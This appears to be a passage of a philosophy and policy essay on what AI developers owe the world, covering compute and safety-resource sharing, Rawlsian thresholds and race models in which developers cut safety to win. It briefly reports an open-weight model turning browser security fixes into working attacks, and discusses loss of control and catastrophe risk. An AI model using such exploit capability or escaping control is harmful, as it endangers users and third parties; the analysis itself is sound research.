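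Sahebi and Formosa (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Global Justice*, also set a minimum, but they define it by what people can do and be. They use the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of ten central capabilities, which includes bodily health, practical reason and control over one's environment. A life of dignity requires a minimum level of each. This approach has an advantage over counting income or chips because people benefit differently from the same resource. For example, in one of the tests they cite, ChatGPT translated Javanese less well than French, so a Javanese speaker with equal access benefited less than a French speaker.

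Sahebi and Formosa argue that the AI industry pushes down people who are already near a threshold. Kenyan workers labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI for less than $2 an hour. Tin mining has damaged farms, forests and coral reefs on the Indonesian islands of Bangka and Belitung, which are in the chipmaker Nvidia's supply chain. One objection is that a badly paid job may still be better than no job. Sahebi and Formosa respond that the work teaches few skills, that AI may soon replace it, and that most of the gains go elsewhere. Even if all three points are true, they don't show that the workers would be better off if the jobs had never existed.

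A claim based on thresholds ends when everyone is above them. Sahebi and Formosa admit that it is hard to say where the thresholds lie in different places, but they think the evidence of downward pressure is enough to raise a concern about justice. It is, but a donor needs to know the threshold itself to tell when it has given enough. Some of Sahebi and Formosa's complaints are about harm rather than lack of help, and a duty not to harm people has no cut-off point.

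### Beneficence, and how much it may ask

The second argument is about wasted potential. Act consequentialism is the theory that each person must always do whatever has the best results overall. If it is correct, people who control a hugely beneficial technology must spread it in whatever way does the most good. Many philosophers reject the theory, partly because it is so demanding. An engineer who followed it would have to keep giving away her salary until keeping another dollar did as much good as giving it to anyone else.

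Gabriel and Kasirzadeh therefore fall back on a weaker principle that people of many moral views accept: someone who can do something extraordinarily good with little sacrifice ought to do it. Volvo's decision fits this principle well because the company gave up royalties on the seat belt but could go on selling cars.

Building advanced AI, however, takes a great deal of money and effort. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that a sacrifice should be measured against the gain, and that even a large one is minor next to a benefit for billions of people. This removes much of the weaker principle's appeal. If a sacrifice is minor whenever others gain a thousand times as much, a person could be required to give up an arm to save a thousand arms, which most people would consider heroic rather than obligatory. The philosopher Richard Miller holds that the absolute size of a sacrifice always matters.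 Gabriel and Kasirzadeh say his view deserves further scrutiny, but insist that morality can sometimes require substantial sacrifices. That is surely right, but it doesn't settle how large a sacrifice a developer must make.

A better answer is to separate the cost of building a model from the cost of sharing it. Once a company has trained a model, the training money is spent whether or not the company shares it. Letting a rural clinic use the model costs the company only the chip time for the clinic's questions, plus any lost sales. The building cost matters again if investors expect the company to give away so much that they won't fund the next model. This is one reason Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that developers need a fair return.

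Generosity may also become easier to afford. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, consider a future in which AI far exceeds human abilities and makes the world vastly richer. A basic income of $40,000 for each of the world's 7.6 billion people would have cost about $304 trillion a year, nearly four times what the world produced in 2017. In an economy 50 to 75 times larger, it would take only 5 percent of output. They add that an extremely rich state might give everyone on Earth an excellent life for 0.1 percent of its income, so the important thing would be that it gave something. The demandingness objection has little force in that world, but it still has force today, when chips are scarce and most AI companies' customers do not yet live in such abundance.

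Gabriel and Kasirzadeh say claims of beneficence are not capped, since it is possible to do good even for people who lack nothing essential. They are right that the recipient's situation sets no cap, but the weaker principle does limit what the giver owes, because the duty stops when helping would cost more than a little. They don't say whether this limit applies to each gift or to the total. Suppose a company receives a hundred requests in a year, each costing 0.1 percent of its annual revenue, and grants them all. It has given up 10 percent, but if the limit applies to each gift, it must still grant the next request of the same size. If the limit applies to the total, the company has something like a yearly budget and may stop when it is spent, even though more good remains to be done.

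### The luck of birth

A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before age five than a child born in a high-income country. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, like Pogge, think it unfair that the accident of birthplace should matter so much. They also think that fortunate people have some duty to reduce the unfairness, and that access to technologies such as electricity has always had a large effect on people's chances in life. Sharing the benefits of AI would be one way to fulfil that duty. The argument doesn't depend on why some countries are poor, so Rawls's claims about political culture don't refute it.

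Gabriel and Kasirzadeh respond to the objection that the poor have no claim to AI in particular because money would do instead. They argue that technology is an unusually powerful means of changing life chances, and that rich countries are not transferring the money that might replace it.

The more serious doubt is whether bad luck creates duties at all. If lightning strikes one house and spares the next, it isn't obvious that the neighbours wrong anyone by not paying for the repairs. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh associate this doubt with the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick, and with the view that duties arise only from wrongdoing or within certain institutions. They say that defenders of the argument can maintain their position because fairness matters to people in ordinary life, and that the world economy provides a further reason anyway. Someone who already denies that luck creates duties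 still has no new reason to change his mind, so the argument mainly persuades people who share its first premise.

On this view, the claim has no cap, because it exists wherever people's prospects are unequal through no choice of their own. This is a relative target, in the terms used for Rawls. If AI added thirty healthy years to life in rich countries and ten everywhere else, everyone would be better off, but the claim would grow stronger.

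### The shared stock of knowledge

AI companies build on logic, statistics and writing that they did not create. They also rely on public research, power grids and workers educated by others. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh base two arguments on this. The first is that science is a joint practice that has lasted for centuries, with a norm that those who draw on shared knowledge should add to it. The second is that everyone who helps to make something should get something back, including people who are contributing to AI now, such as teachers, miners and taxpayers.

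Nozick argued that people do not usually have to pay for public goods they passively enjoy. If a woman plants a front garden that passers-by admire, she can't charge them for it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI developers differ from passers-by because they gather public knowledge on an industrial scale and sell what they make from it. They are more like a firm that runs paid tours of the garden. The tours don't harm the flowers, but it seems fair that the gardener should get something in return.

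Their other reply is that Nozick was discussing what people may be forced to pay. A company might owe a contribution in fairness even if nobody had the right to force it to pay. This reply preserves the duty, but a company can easily ignore a duty that nobody may enforce.

A developer could also say that it has already paid, through wages, taxes and its suppliers' bills. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh doubt that these payments are fair to everyone, citing people who mine rare earth minerals. They are probably right about some miners, but the natural remedy for underpaying miners is to pay them more rather than to give all humanity a benefit.

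It is also hard to believe that everyone has contributed. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh themselves raise the cases of young children and people living on remote islands. They suggest that it is practical to let everyone benefit, since nobody can trace each person's contribution. Alternatively, one could add the premise that humanity owns the Earth's natural resources in common, and so is owed a return when companies use them.

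The practical argument is weaker than it looks because the general pattern of contributions is clear, even though nobody can measure individual contributions exactly. More than half of online content is in English, according to Sahebi and Formosa, and the research universities behind modern AI are mostly in rich countries. Payment by contribution might therefore send most of the money to people who are already well off. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) uses similar facts to reach the more cautious conclusion that the country hosting a leading AI firm does not have the only legitimate claim on its profits, a point that holds even if some people contributed nothing.

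Gabriel and Kasirzadeh don't say whether the claim is capped, but a debt for contributions seems to be limited for any one model. A contributor is owed a fair share of what the product earns, and once the developer has paid it, the contributor's poverty is no reason to pay more under this argument. But each new model draws on the common stock again, so the debt recurs for as long as companies keep making new ones.

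### Unjust economic institutions

In their fifth argument, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh agree with Beitz, Cohen and Sabel that principles of justice apply to the world economy as well as within countries. They think the present economy fails to meet even undemanding principles, and point to the 650 million people who go hungry and the 150 million children whose growth is stunted. They argue that everyone who takes part in an unjust system shares a duty to correct it, and that those with more power bear more of that duty. Developers of advanced AI profit from the system and are unusually able to change its results.

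They describe the figures only as grounds for a presumption, and hunger alone doesn't prove that the rules caused it. They also cite particular rules, such as trade terms that shelter industries in rich countries. But an AI developer may fairly object that it didn't write the world's trade rules, and that the governments that did should repair the damage. The reply is again that the developer benefits from the rules, and that others can be called on when those with the main responsibility do nothing.

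Sahebi and Formosa have more to say about how far a developer benefits from injustice, which is partly a question of fact. In 2024 Nvidia reported that 37 of the 237 smelters and refiners in its supply chain were getting minerals from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or a neighbouring country, where mining has been linked to violence and forced displacement. Buying from the region doesn't prove that the minerals came from an abusive mine, but it ties a chip to a possible injustice much more specifically than the claim that everyone takes part in the world economy.

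Whether this claim has a limit depends on the principle of justice behind it, which Gabriel and Kasirzadeh leave open. If justice requires only that everyone has enough, the claim ends when they do. If justice follows a global version of Rawls's difference principle, the claim continues as long as a change could help the worst off. On either view, a duty that exists only to offset unfair rules should end when the rules are fair and the people they harmed have been compensated.

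### What inventors may keep

The Chamberlens might have said that because they had invented the forceps, they could do as they liked with them. Many people feel some sympathy for this kind of claim. Article 27 also protects the "moral and material interests" of authors. And if people shouldn't suffer for bad luck, perhaps they should be allowed to keep what they gain by skill and effort.

Some libertarians derive property rights from self-ownership. They argue that people own themselves, so they own their labour, and so they own what they make with it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh object to the last step. Owning something imposes a duty on everyone else not to interfere with it, and it is hard to explain how one person's act could impose that duty without their agreement. This is even harder to explain when many people helped to make the thing, or when others need it to live.

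This is a good reply to a patent holder, who wants to stop other people from using an idea. If the Chamberlens had claimed an exclusive right to forceps, they would have had to explain why Palfijn couldn't make forceps he had designed himself. But they only kept their design secret, which is much easier to defend than stopping others from using an idea. An AI company that keeps its model's weights secret is in a similar position. To show that the company acts wrongly, one needs a duty to share, such as a duty of beneficence, and not merely an objection to exclusive property.

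Gabriel and Kasirzadeh can accept most of what a moderate defender of property wants. Their view allows large rewards for inventors, who may deserve them and whose rewards pay for further inventions. It also allows developers to meet the claim by selling their products cheaply and widely. The two sides would then disagree mainly about how much everyone is owed. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh say that "something significant" is owed to all in a world like ours, and they list what would affect the amount, but they give no figure or formula. A company that offered a limited free version of its chatbot everywhere could say it had complied, and the Central Claim alone would not settle whether it had.

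### From benefits to compute and safety resources

People can benefit from AI without having any chips, as a woman does when her doctor uses AI to read her scan. For Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, wider access to computing power is only one possible way to spread the benefits. Safety resources are even less closely related to the Central Claim, which sets aside the control of risk. More argument is therefore needed to show that people with a claim to benefit from AI also have a claim to the means of building it or protecting themselves from it.

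The five arguments also concern individual people, while the actors who lack compute are often organisations. Claims based on hunger or country of birth don't apply directly to a start-up with too few chips. Under most of the arguments, it can have a claim only on behalf of the people it would serve.

The human-rights argument is the easiest to extend to sharing these resources, at least with defenders. If criminals use AI to hack into hospitals, and the best feasible protection is a tool that a developer already has, the patients' right to health gives them a claim that their hospital should get the tool. A similar argument applies to tools that detect AI-generated deception. Sahebi and Formosa note that developers train the best of these mainly on English, which leaves speakers of other languages less protected.

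Sahebi and Formosa nevertheless treat some harms as safety issues rather than matters of global justice, such as errors that accumulate because people in rich countries use AI so much. This distinction may be hard to maintain, because a poor country that quickly adopts medical chatbots could face just as many errors and have no public body able to test the software.

The argument from shared knowledge supports sharing safety methods and evaluation code. A laboratory that relies on published safety research but keeps its own findings secret benefits from shared knowledge without contributing to it, though Gabriel and Kasirzadeh allow secrecy where publication would be dangerous. The argument supports sharing computing power less strongly, since scientists are expected to share their results, but few people think they must also share their equipment. One could stretch it to cover research grants,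 some of which would be spent on compute, because Gabriel and Kasirzadeh would like developers to reinvest in the people who sustain science.

Beneficence also favours sharing safety methods, because copying them costs so little. Sharing chips costs real money, and the good it does may be uncertain. Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing some AI technologies could bring a lagging state close enough to the leader to tempt it into a race. The two remaining arguments support sharing compute only with extra premises. The argument from birth luck would require sharing chips if people could not have fair prospects without computing power in their own country, which is doubtful, since a country can prosper from cars without making any. The argument from unjust institutions would require it if unfair rules had caused the shortage, or if chips were the best remedy for some other injustice.

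A better argument for sharing safety resources may be that developing advanced technology often exposes many people to risk, and those people may be owed compensation. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention this idea in a single sentence, in a list of arguments they leave for later.

Bostrom and colleagues imagine a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If building superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, she shares the risk without having agreed to it, so in fairness she should also share the benefits if all goes well. They conclude more generally that public policy should consider compensating people for risks that others impose on them, especially when nobody could compensate them afterwards. Compensation would be impossible after AI had destroyed humanity. Economists call an uncompensated cost to third parties an externality, and *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026)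 lists catastrophic risk from frontier AI as a possible one.

The compensation owed would be very hard to calculate. Suppose, for illustration, that a project gives each of eight billion people a one-in-a-million chance of being killed, and that compensation for a death is $1 million. Each person is then owed $1, for a total of $8 billion. If the chance is one in ten thousand, each is owed $100 and the total is $800 billion, more than America's biggest technology companies will spend on computing clusters this year. Nobody can measure the probability well enough to choose between those totals. Bostrom and colleagues also warn that charging innovators for the risks they create, while ignoring the benefits to others, could discourage useful work.

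But compensation can take other and better forms than money. A family living next to a store of explosives would usually prefer a blast wall to a cheque. Similarly, a developer that exposes people to danger should first reduce the danger, and then help them protect themselves, for example by paying for independent tests of its models or giving hospitals early warning of weaknesses in their software. In this argument, unlike in the Central Claim, safety resources are the most direct way to give people what they are owed.

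This claim would be limited by the size of the risk and would last as long as the developer kept imposing that risk. It doesn't depend on who is richer. A Swiss banker is exposed to the same catastrophe as the girl in Azerbaijan and would have a claim too. A small laboratory that trained a dangerous model would owe compensation even though it lacked chips.

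## How AI capability differs from a society's wealth

Rawls meant his cut-off for societies, and nobody appears to have published work applying it to AI developers. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite *The Law of Peoples*, but they ask who should benefit from AI. In a separate essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Gabriel uses Rawls to judge AI systems within one society. Applying the cut-off to developers therefore means using Rawls's premises to reason about cases he never considered.

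His argument depends on certain features of wealth and of the societies that hold it. A society can have enough wealth however much its neighbours have, and receiving some does not make it a danger to others. The institutions that wealth pays for will last if people maintain them. A society that fails mostly harms its own members. A society is also a people, with a claim to govern itself. AI capability, meaning what an actor can do with the AI it builds or uses, lacks some of these features and has others only in part.

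### The value of a lead

In Rawls's story, the industrial country can double its wealth without making the pastoral country's courts any worse. A lead in AI is different when part of its value comes from rivals being behind. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the examples of share trading and litigation, where having a slightly better model may bring most of the rewards because the aim is to beat an opponent.

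*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies the idea to states. In its model, a state's security is m − ψn, where m is the state's own AI capability, n is its rival's, and the positive number ψ measures how much the rival's capability threatens it. Suppose ψ is one half, a leading state has 100 units of capability and a weaker one has 20. The weaker state's security is 20 − 50, or −30. If both states double their capability, the weaker state's security falls to 40 − 100, or −60, even though it can do twice as much with AI.

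The same formula explains why leaders may refuse to share things they can copy and still keep. The leader's security starts at 100 − 10, or 90. If the leader gives the weaker state another 20 units and loses none itself, the weaker state's security rises from −30 to −10, but the leader's falls to 80.

The formula treats every other state as a rival. Between allies, or between a company and a hospital, ψ could be zero or even negative. The formula also treats each unit of capability as equally threatening, which is doubtful. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that AI far beyond human ability would give a decisive military advantage only if it brought a very rapid leap in military power and undermined other states' ability to threaten nuclear retaliation. If the gains came gradually, other states could keep up. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the view that military strength will still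 depend mainly on large numbers of weapons such as drones. A lead in AI is clearly worth something to a state, but estimates of its value differ enormously.

Wealth is partly positional too. Cass (2023), in *Positional Goods and Social Equality*, recalls Adam Smith's remark that the Greeks and Romans lived comfortably without linen, while an English day-labourer of Smith's time would have been ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. A poorer people with a decent government may have no reason for shame, as Rawls thought, but a decent government can't stop a stronger state's cyberattack. Rawls also holds that every people has an interest in its independence, so a large gap in military AI could matter even on his theory.

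If the problem is the gap between two states, the leader could reduce it by slowing down instead of sharing, and a treaty against certain attacks might make the gap matter less. Both options may be safer than handing over military technology, so the gap does not by itself require leaders to share until it closes.

### Gifts that add to the danger

Money can buy weapons, but Rawls limits assistance to societies that are not aggressive. This safeguard is weaker for AI because thieves may copy a peaceful recipient's model, or customers may misuse it. Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities to appear first in models built by the largest investors in compute, and then to spread as costs fall.

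Shared computing power is easier to take back than shared data, algorithms or trained models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) describes chips as excludable, meaning that their owner can prevent others from using them. The other resources are much harder to control because anyone can copy them, and a developer that publishes its model's weights can never recall them.

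Help for defenders can also be useful to attackers. A security fix protects the people who install it, but until they do, it also shows attackers where to look for the flaw. Epoch AI's researchers tested whether GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into attacks before the fixes reached users. The model built working attacks on six recent versions for about $1,000 each, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. The researchers could not repeat the result with Chrome.

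Safety research can have a similar side effect. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to teach a model how to respond, made chatbots better behaved and much more useful to customers, which may have sped up the development of stronger models.

A duty to share AI resources therefore needs to specify both how much is enough and how much danger is acceptable, and a donor may reach the danger limit before the recipient has enough. For example, a laboratory might have too few chips to test its model properly and no secure place to keep a more capable one. More chips would let it run the tests, but also train a model it couldn't protect. The donor might do better to run the tests itself and send the laboratory the results.

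### Ageing chips and a moving frontier

Keeping up in computing requires much more than maintenance, because an actor falls behind when others improve. A well-ordered society also has to repair its courthouses and train new judges, but its courts do not become less just when a neighbour's courts improve.

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips rose by about 49 percent a year from early 2023 to the end of 2025. If that continues, a laboratory could match $1 million worth of today's chips for about $670,000 in one year and $300,000 in three. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that by January 2026 the H100 had dropped below a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue, and the newer B300 accounted for most of that revenue.

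An old chip still does the calculations it did when it was new. Its age matters a great deal to a developer trying to keep up with the leaders, but much less to a hospital that wants to run the same program every night.

According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a record-holder that stopped growing would have an eighth of the new record-holder's computing power after 21 months. Even rich countries struggle to keep pace. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) expect the very large projects planned in France and Australia to match, at best, what industry leaders built years earlier.

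### Failures that harm outsiders

Rawls can leave the pastoral country to live with its choice because that choice affects hardly anyone else. A failing state can harm its neighbours through war or disease, but its own people usually suffer most. By contrast, a developer that spends little on safety may do most of its harm in countries that had no part in its decisions, for example if it loses control of a model or criminals steal one. The developer's responsibility for its choices may be a good reason to refuse it money, but it doesn't justify leaving people in those countries unprotected.

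The danger to outsiders is also a reason to help that doesn't depend on the recipient being poor. The leading developers would have the same reason to share a safety technique with a careless company whether it was rich or poor.

A shortage of resources is also not a reliable sign of danger. An actor with few chips may be unable to build anything that threatens other people, so giving it chips could create the risk the donor hoped to prevent. If Pilz and colleagues are right that dangerous capabilities appear first at the largest developers, many poorer actors need protection from those developers more than help becoming like them. Whether a particular gift lowers the total risk depends on how it changes the donor's and the recipient's chances of causing a disaster.

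A company that expects others to pay for its safety work has a reason to spend less on it. Rawls's concern for responsibility supports making careless developers pay through regulation or legal liability. But liability works only if the developer can pay, and a small company could cause damage costing far more than the company is worth.

### Companies and peoples

Unlike a people, a company has no claim to run its own affairs without outside control. Governments can inspect it, restrict what it sells or close it down, and its shareholders can sell it. Any duty to help a company must therefore be based on the interests of the people its work affects, including those who have never used its products but whom its models could harm.

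This gives donors more freedom to set conditions. A donor could ask a start-up to accept inspections and abandon its riskiest project in exchange for compute. Similar demands on a country would raise Rawls's worries about paternalism.

The donor may also be able to help the people without helping the company. Suppose a start-up makes a diagnostic tool for rural clinics but can't afford to test it. If a competitor already sells a safe tool at the same price, the patients don't need the start-up to stay in business. If nobody else makes one, the patients' claim may require someone to pay for the tests. The duty ends when the patients have a tool they can rely on, even if the start-up is still short of money or has gone bankrupt.

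A public AI institute in a poorer country is a harder case because it is an organisation that acts on behalf of a people. A donor may reasonably insist that the institute protect a dangerous model from theft, because a stolen model could harm people anywhere. The donor has much less standing to tell the institute which languages or diseases to work on.

### Skill and institutions

Rawls's claim that resources achieve little without good institutions applies well to AI. Sastry and colleagues point out that data, algorithms and compute all require skilled people. The inventors of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, used about as much data and compute as earlier researchers had. Pilz and colleagues warn that abundant compute does not guarantee a powerful model, since training one across thousands of chips is difficult engineering.

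Public administration also matters. Phillips-Robins and his co-authors found, in a financial model of data centres, that the speed of getting one running mattered most. Opening a year late would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American centre more than $500 million over its life, more than a doubling of its electricity price would. India would rise from fifth to second in their ranking of countries if its projects took a year less. The model measures commercial returns rather than safety, but safety researchers can't use donated chips either until they are connected to the grid.

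Technical skill is probably easier to share than political culture. A donor can train a team of security engineers in a few years without asking a country to change its customs. Keeping the engineers may be harder, because a leading developer can pay them much more.

Rawls conjectured that hardly any society is too poor to become well-ordered. Similarly, perhaps no developer has too few chips to avoid causing serious harm, since a laboratory that can't afford to test a powerful model can decide not to build or release it. This is plausible, and it weakens a developer's claim that others should pay for its tests. But it doesn't apply to defenders such as hospitals, which can't avoid an attack by deciding not to build AI.

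### A worked example

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of progress in chips and algorithms. Better chips let a developer buy more calculations with the same money, and better algorithms get more performance from the same calculations. This makes a given level of performance cheaper (the access effect) and lets a given budget buy more performance (the performance effect). Because the leaders also benefit from the performance effect, they can stay ahead even as more actors gain a particular capability.

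In one illustration, a large investor is the first to train a model with some new capability. After further progress, a medium-sized company can afford to train a model with the same capability, and eventually an individual can too. By then, the large investor has a much better model. The access effect therefore makes absolute targets cheaper to meet, while the performance effect makes relative targets harder to meet.

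Epoch AI's figures show how fast the two kinds of target can diverge. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Roodman and Bye (2026) find in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, or standard test, has fallen about 13-fold a year.

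Suppose a donor makes a one-time grant of chips equal to 1 percent of the computing power sold in one quarter. Suppose also that the recipient has a safety task costing $1.3 million today, and that the task's cost falls as fast as the cost of reaching a given benchmark score.

| | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original grant as a share of quarterly chip sales | 1% | 0.4% | 0.16% |
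| Size of a new grant worth 1% of quarterly sales (original grant = 1) | 1 | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| Cost of the fixed task | $1.3 million | $100,000 | about $7,700 |

The recipient's chips are as fast as before, but they make up a much smaller share of the market. The $1.3 million that paid for the task once at the start would pay for it 13 times after one year and 169 times after two.

The first row depends on what the donor uses for comparison. Growth in chip sales has slowed from about sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, though they are not statistically significant. The leading developers' spending on compute is growing faster than the market, fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At that rate, a sum equal to 1 percent of Anthropic's spending today would equal 0.25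 percent in a year and about 0.06 percent in two. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* measures the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. That capacity grew 4.6-fold while computing power grew 2.6-fold, so a grant of older chips would fall behind faster by this measure.

The cost figures are less certain. Roodman and Bye's average comes from five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and they warn against reading it as exact. The cost of a given score falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. At the slower rate, the $1.3 million task would cost about $277,000 after one year and $59,000 after two. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that the cost falls between about threefold and a thousandfold a year, depending on the method and the level of performance.

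Safety work also needs people to decide what to test and to check the results. If wages made up $300,000 of the $1.3 million and stayed the same, the task would cost about $377,000 after one year and $306,000 after two, nearly all of it wages. A donor that gave only chips would then be covering a small and shrinking share of the cost.

### Which kind of target safety needs

Controlling one's own AI system seems to require meeting an absolute target. For example, a clinic's chatbot must not reveal patients' records or recommend a fatal dose. The work needed to prevent this depends on the chatbot and the clinic, not on the latest model from OpenAI. If the clinic keeps the same chatbot, testing it should become cheaper every year, and a donor can expect to eventually meet the clinic's need in full.

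Developers rarely keep the same model, however. Falling costs let them build more capable models on the same budget, and these may fail in new ways. The safety work therefore grows with the recipient's ambitions, even if the recipient never tries to catch up with the leading developers. A donor could limit its duty by promising to help make one named model safe and leaving the developer to pay for the safety of any stronger model it chooses to build. This follows Rawls's idea that people should bear the consequences of their choices, but only if someone can stop the developer from releasing a stronger model untested.

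Defence seems to need a relative target, since a hospital has to withstand whatever tools its attackers have. Those tools are usually somewhat behind the frontier. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind. The hospital doesn't have to match the leading developers, but its attackers' tools improve a few months after the developers' models do. Attacks may also become cheaper. A 13-fold fall in a year would cut the cost of the Firefox attack from $1,000 to $77, although nobody has shown that the cost of attacks follows the cost of benchmark scores.

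Speed and cost can also decide contests between cyber attackers and defenders, along with the capability of their models. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) observes that a fast model can beat a smarter one in a race, and that a cheap one may win if the number of attacks decides the outcome. A hospital with the best model could lose to an attacker with a worse one if it could afford to search its own systems for weaknesses only once a month. It needs enough computing time as well as access to a good model.

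A supporter of bounded duties can reply that adequate defence is still a threshold. The hospital has enough when it can keep treating patients through the attacks it is likely to face, and it has no claim to as many chips as Google. This is a good reply. The labourer in Adam Smith's example wants to appear in public without shame, and that aim stays the same even if the clothes it requires become more expensive. Cass makes the general point that how much of such goods is enough may depend on what other people have. A duty to provide adequate defence therefore requires making sure that people have enough, rather than making them equal.

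But the duty may still go on indefinitely. A society that has become well-ordered can usually stay so by its own efforts, whereas a hospital that was secure in June could be vulnerable by December, even if it had changed nothing, because attackers had obtained a better model. A donor that had met its duty in June would then have to meet it again. The donor could stop for good only if the hospital had the staff and income to keep up by itself, or if the hospital's safety no longer depended so much on the quality of its attackers' tools.

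Cass discusses a similar solution for education. A degree is worth less when other applicants have better ones, but a rule against rewarding qualifications that a job doesn't need would make the difference matter less. Similar measures are possible in computer security. A hospital that keeps offline copies of its records can restore them after an attack, however capable the attacker's model was. If software companies delivered fixes to users before revealing the details, attackers would have less time to work out the flaws from the fixes, though this is difficult when the program's code is public. These measures cost money, but they don't have to improve every time frontier models do.

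For the threats that remain, Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers use their stronger models to find weaknesses before weaker models can exploit them. The hospital would then need a head start long enough to make repairs, which is much less than needing to match the leaders' capability. In some fields even a long head start may not be enough. The researchers warn that a very capable protein-prediction model might not easily find cures for toxic agents developed with a somewhat weaker model. If so, no amount of help would protect defenders adequately, and it would be better to keep the dangerous capability from spreading.

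## Two unequal developers: when help lowers the risk for both

Even a leading developer that rejects the moral arguments for helping a weaker one may have a selfish reason to help, because a disaster at the weaker company could ruin the leader too. This reason holds only if the help lowers the total risk, after accounting for any change in how the two companies behave. Economists and political scientists have studied such changes with mathematical models of races to build a risky technology.

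### An example with invented numbers

In a hypothetical example, a strong developer has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster in some period, and a weak one has a 20 percent chance. A disaster at either company is equally bad for both, and the two risks are independent. The chance of no disaster is therefore 0.95 × 0.80, or 76 percent.

The strong developer has one unit of safety effort to spare, perhaps a team of testers for a year. Its engineers have already fixed the obvious faults, so keeping the team would cut its own risk only from 5 to 4 percent. Lending the team to the weak developer would cut that developer's risk from 20 to 12 percent.

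| Use of the safety effort | Strong developer's risk | Weak developer's risk | Chance of no disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 20% | 76% |
| Kept at home | 4% | 20% | 76.8% |
| Given to the weak developer | 5% | 12% | 83.6% |
| A published method that both can use | 4% | 12% | 84.5% |

Giving the team's effort to the weak developer raises the chance of no disaster by 7.6 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for keeping it. Part of the difference comes from assuming that the team achieves more at the weak developer. But even if the team cut the risk by a fifth at either company, giving would still be better, with a 79.8 percent chance of no disaster compared with 76.8 percent. Whenever the effort would remove the same fraction of either company's risk, it does more good at the company with the higher risk.

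In practice the weaker developer may be safer, because it lacks the chips to build anything dangerous. Published models differ on how fast a follower learns about safety. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) assumes that it learns at half the leader's rate, while *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that both learn at the same rate.

The example also assumes that the weak developer changes nothing else. If the help makes it bolder, giving is still better than keeping until the weak developer's risk rises above about 19.2 percent, where 0.95 × 0.808 gives the same 76.8 percent as keeping. The added boldness would have to undo nearly nine-tenths of the improvement to reach that point. For a published method the limit is 20 percent, because the strong developer also keeps the benefit.

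These margins are wide only because the improvement is large. If the weak developer had too few engineers to act on the testers' findings, and its risk fell only to 19.5 percent, the team would have done more good by staying at its own company.

### How a smaller lead can reduce safety

The stronger developer may react too. In the model of competition in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), helping the second-placed team can make the leader more dangerous.

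Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a less capable team can get ahead by skipping precautions. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. It ranges from 0, when a team values a rival's success as much as its own, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

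Suppose all teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can win by choosing a level just below s − Δ, for a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is s(1 − e). The second team therefore holds back only if s is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

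With enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.8 and the risk of disaster is 20 percent. If someone gives the second team enough chips to halve the lead, the leader's safety falls to 0.4 and the risk triples to 60 percent. The second team still loses the race, and the added risk comes from the leader taking fewer precautions. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that sharing technologies or discoveries could reduce enmity by building trust. But a gift that halves the lead would also have to halve enmity just to keep the risk at 20 percent.

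The number of teams and what they know about each other also affect the risk. Setting μ to 1 and e to 0.5 in the paper's formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Help that brings a new competitor into the race therefore raises the risk here, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than skipping precautions. The top row complicates the case for sharing evaluation tools, since developers use them to learn how capable their models are.

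That implication depends heavily on the assumption that the smallest advantage wins the whole race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let the value of a small advantage vary. Rivals who learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. Public information is safer than private information unless small leads are highly decisive. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, add that developers don't yet know what it would take to build transformative AI, so they can't calculate exactly how much safety to give up to win.

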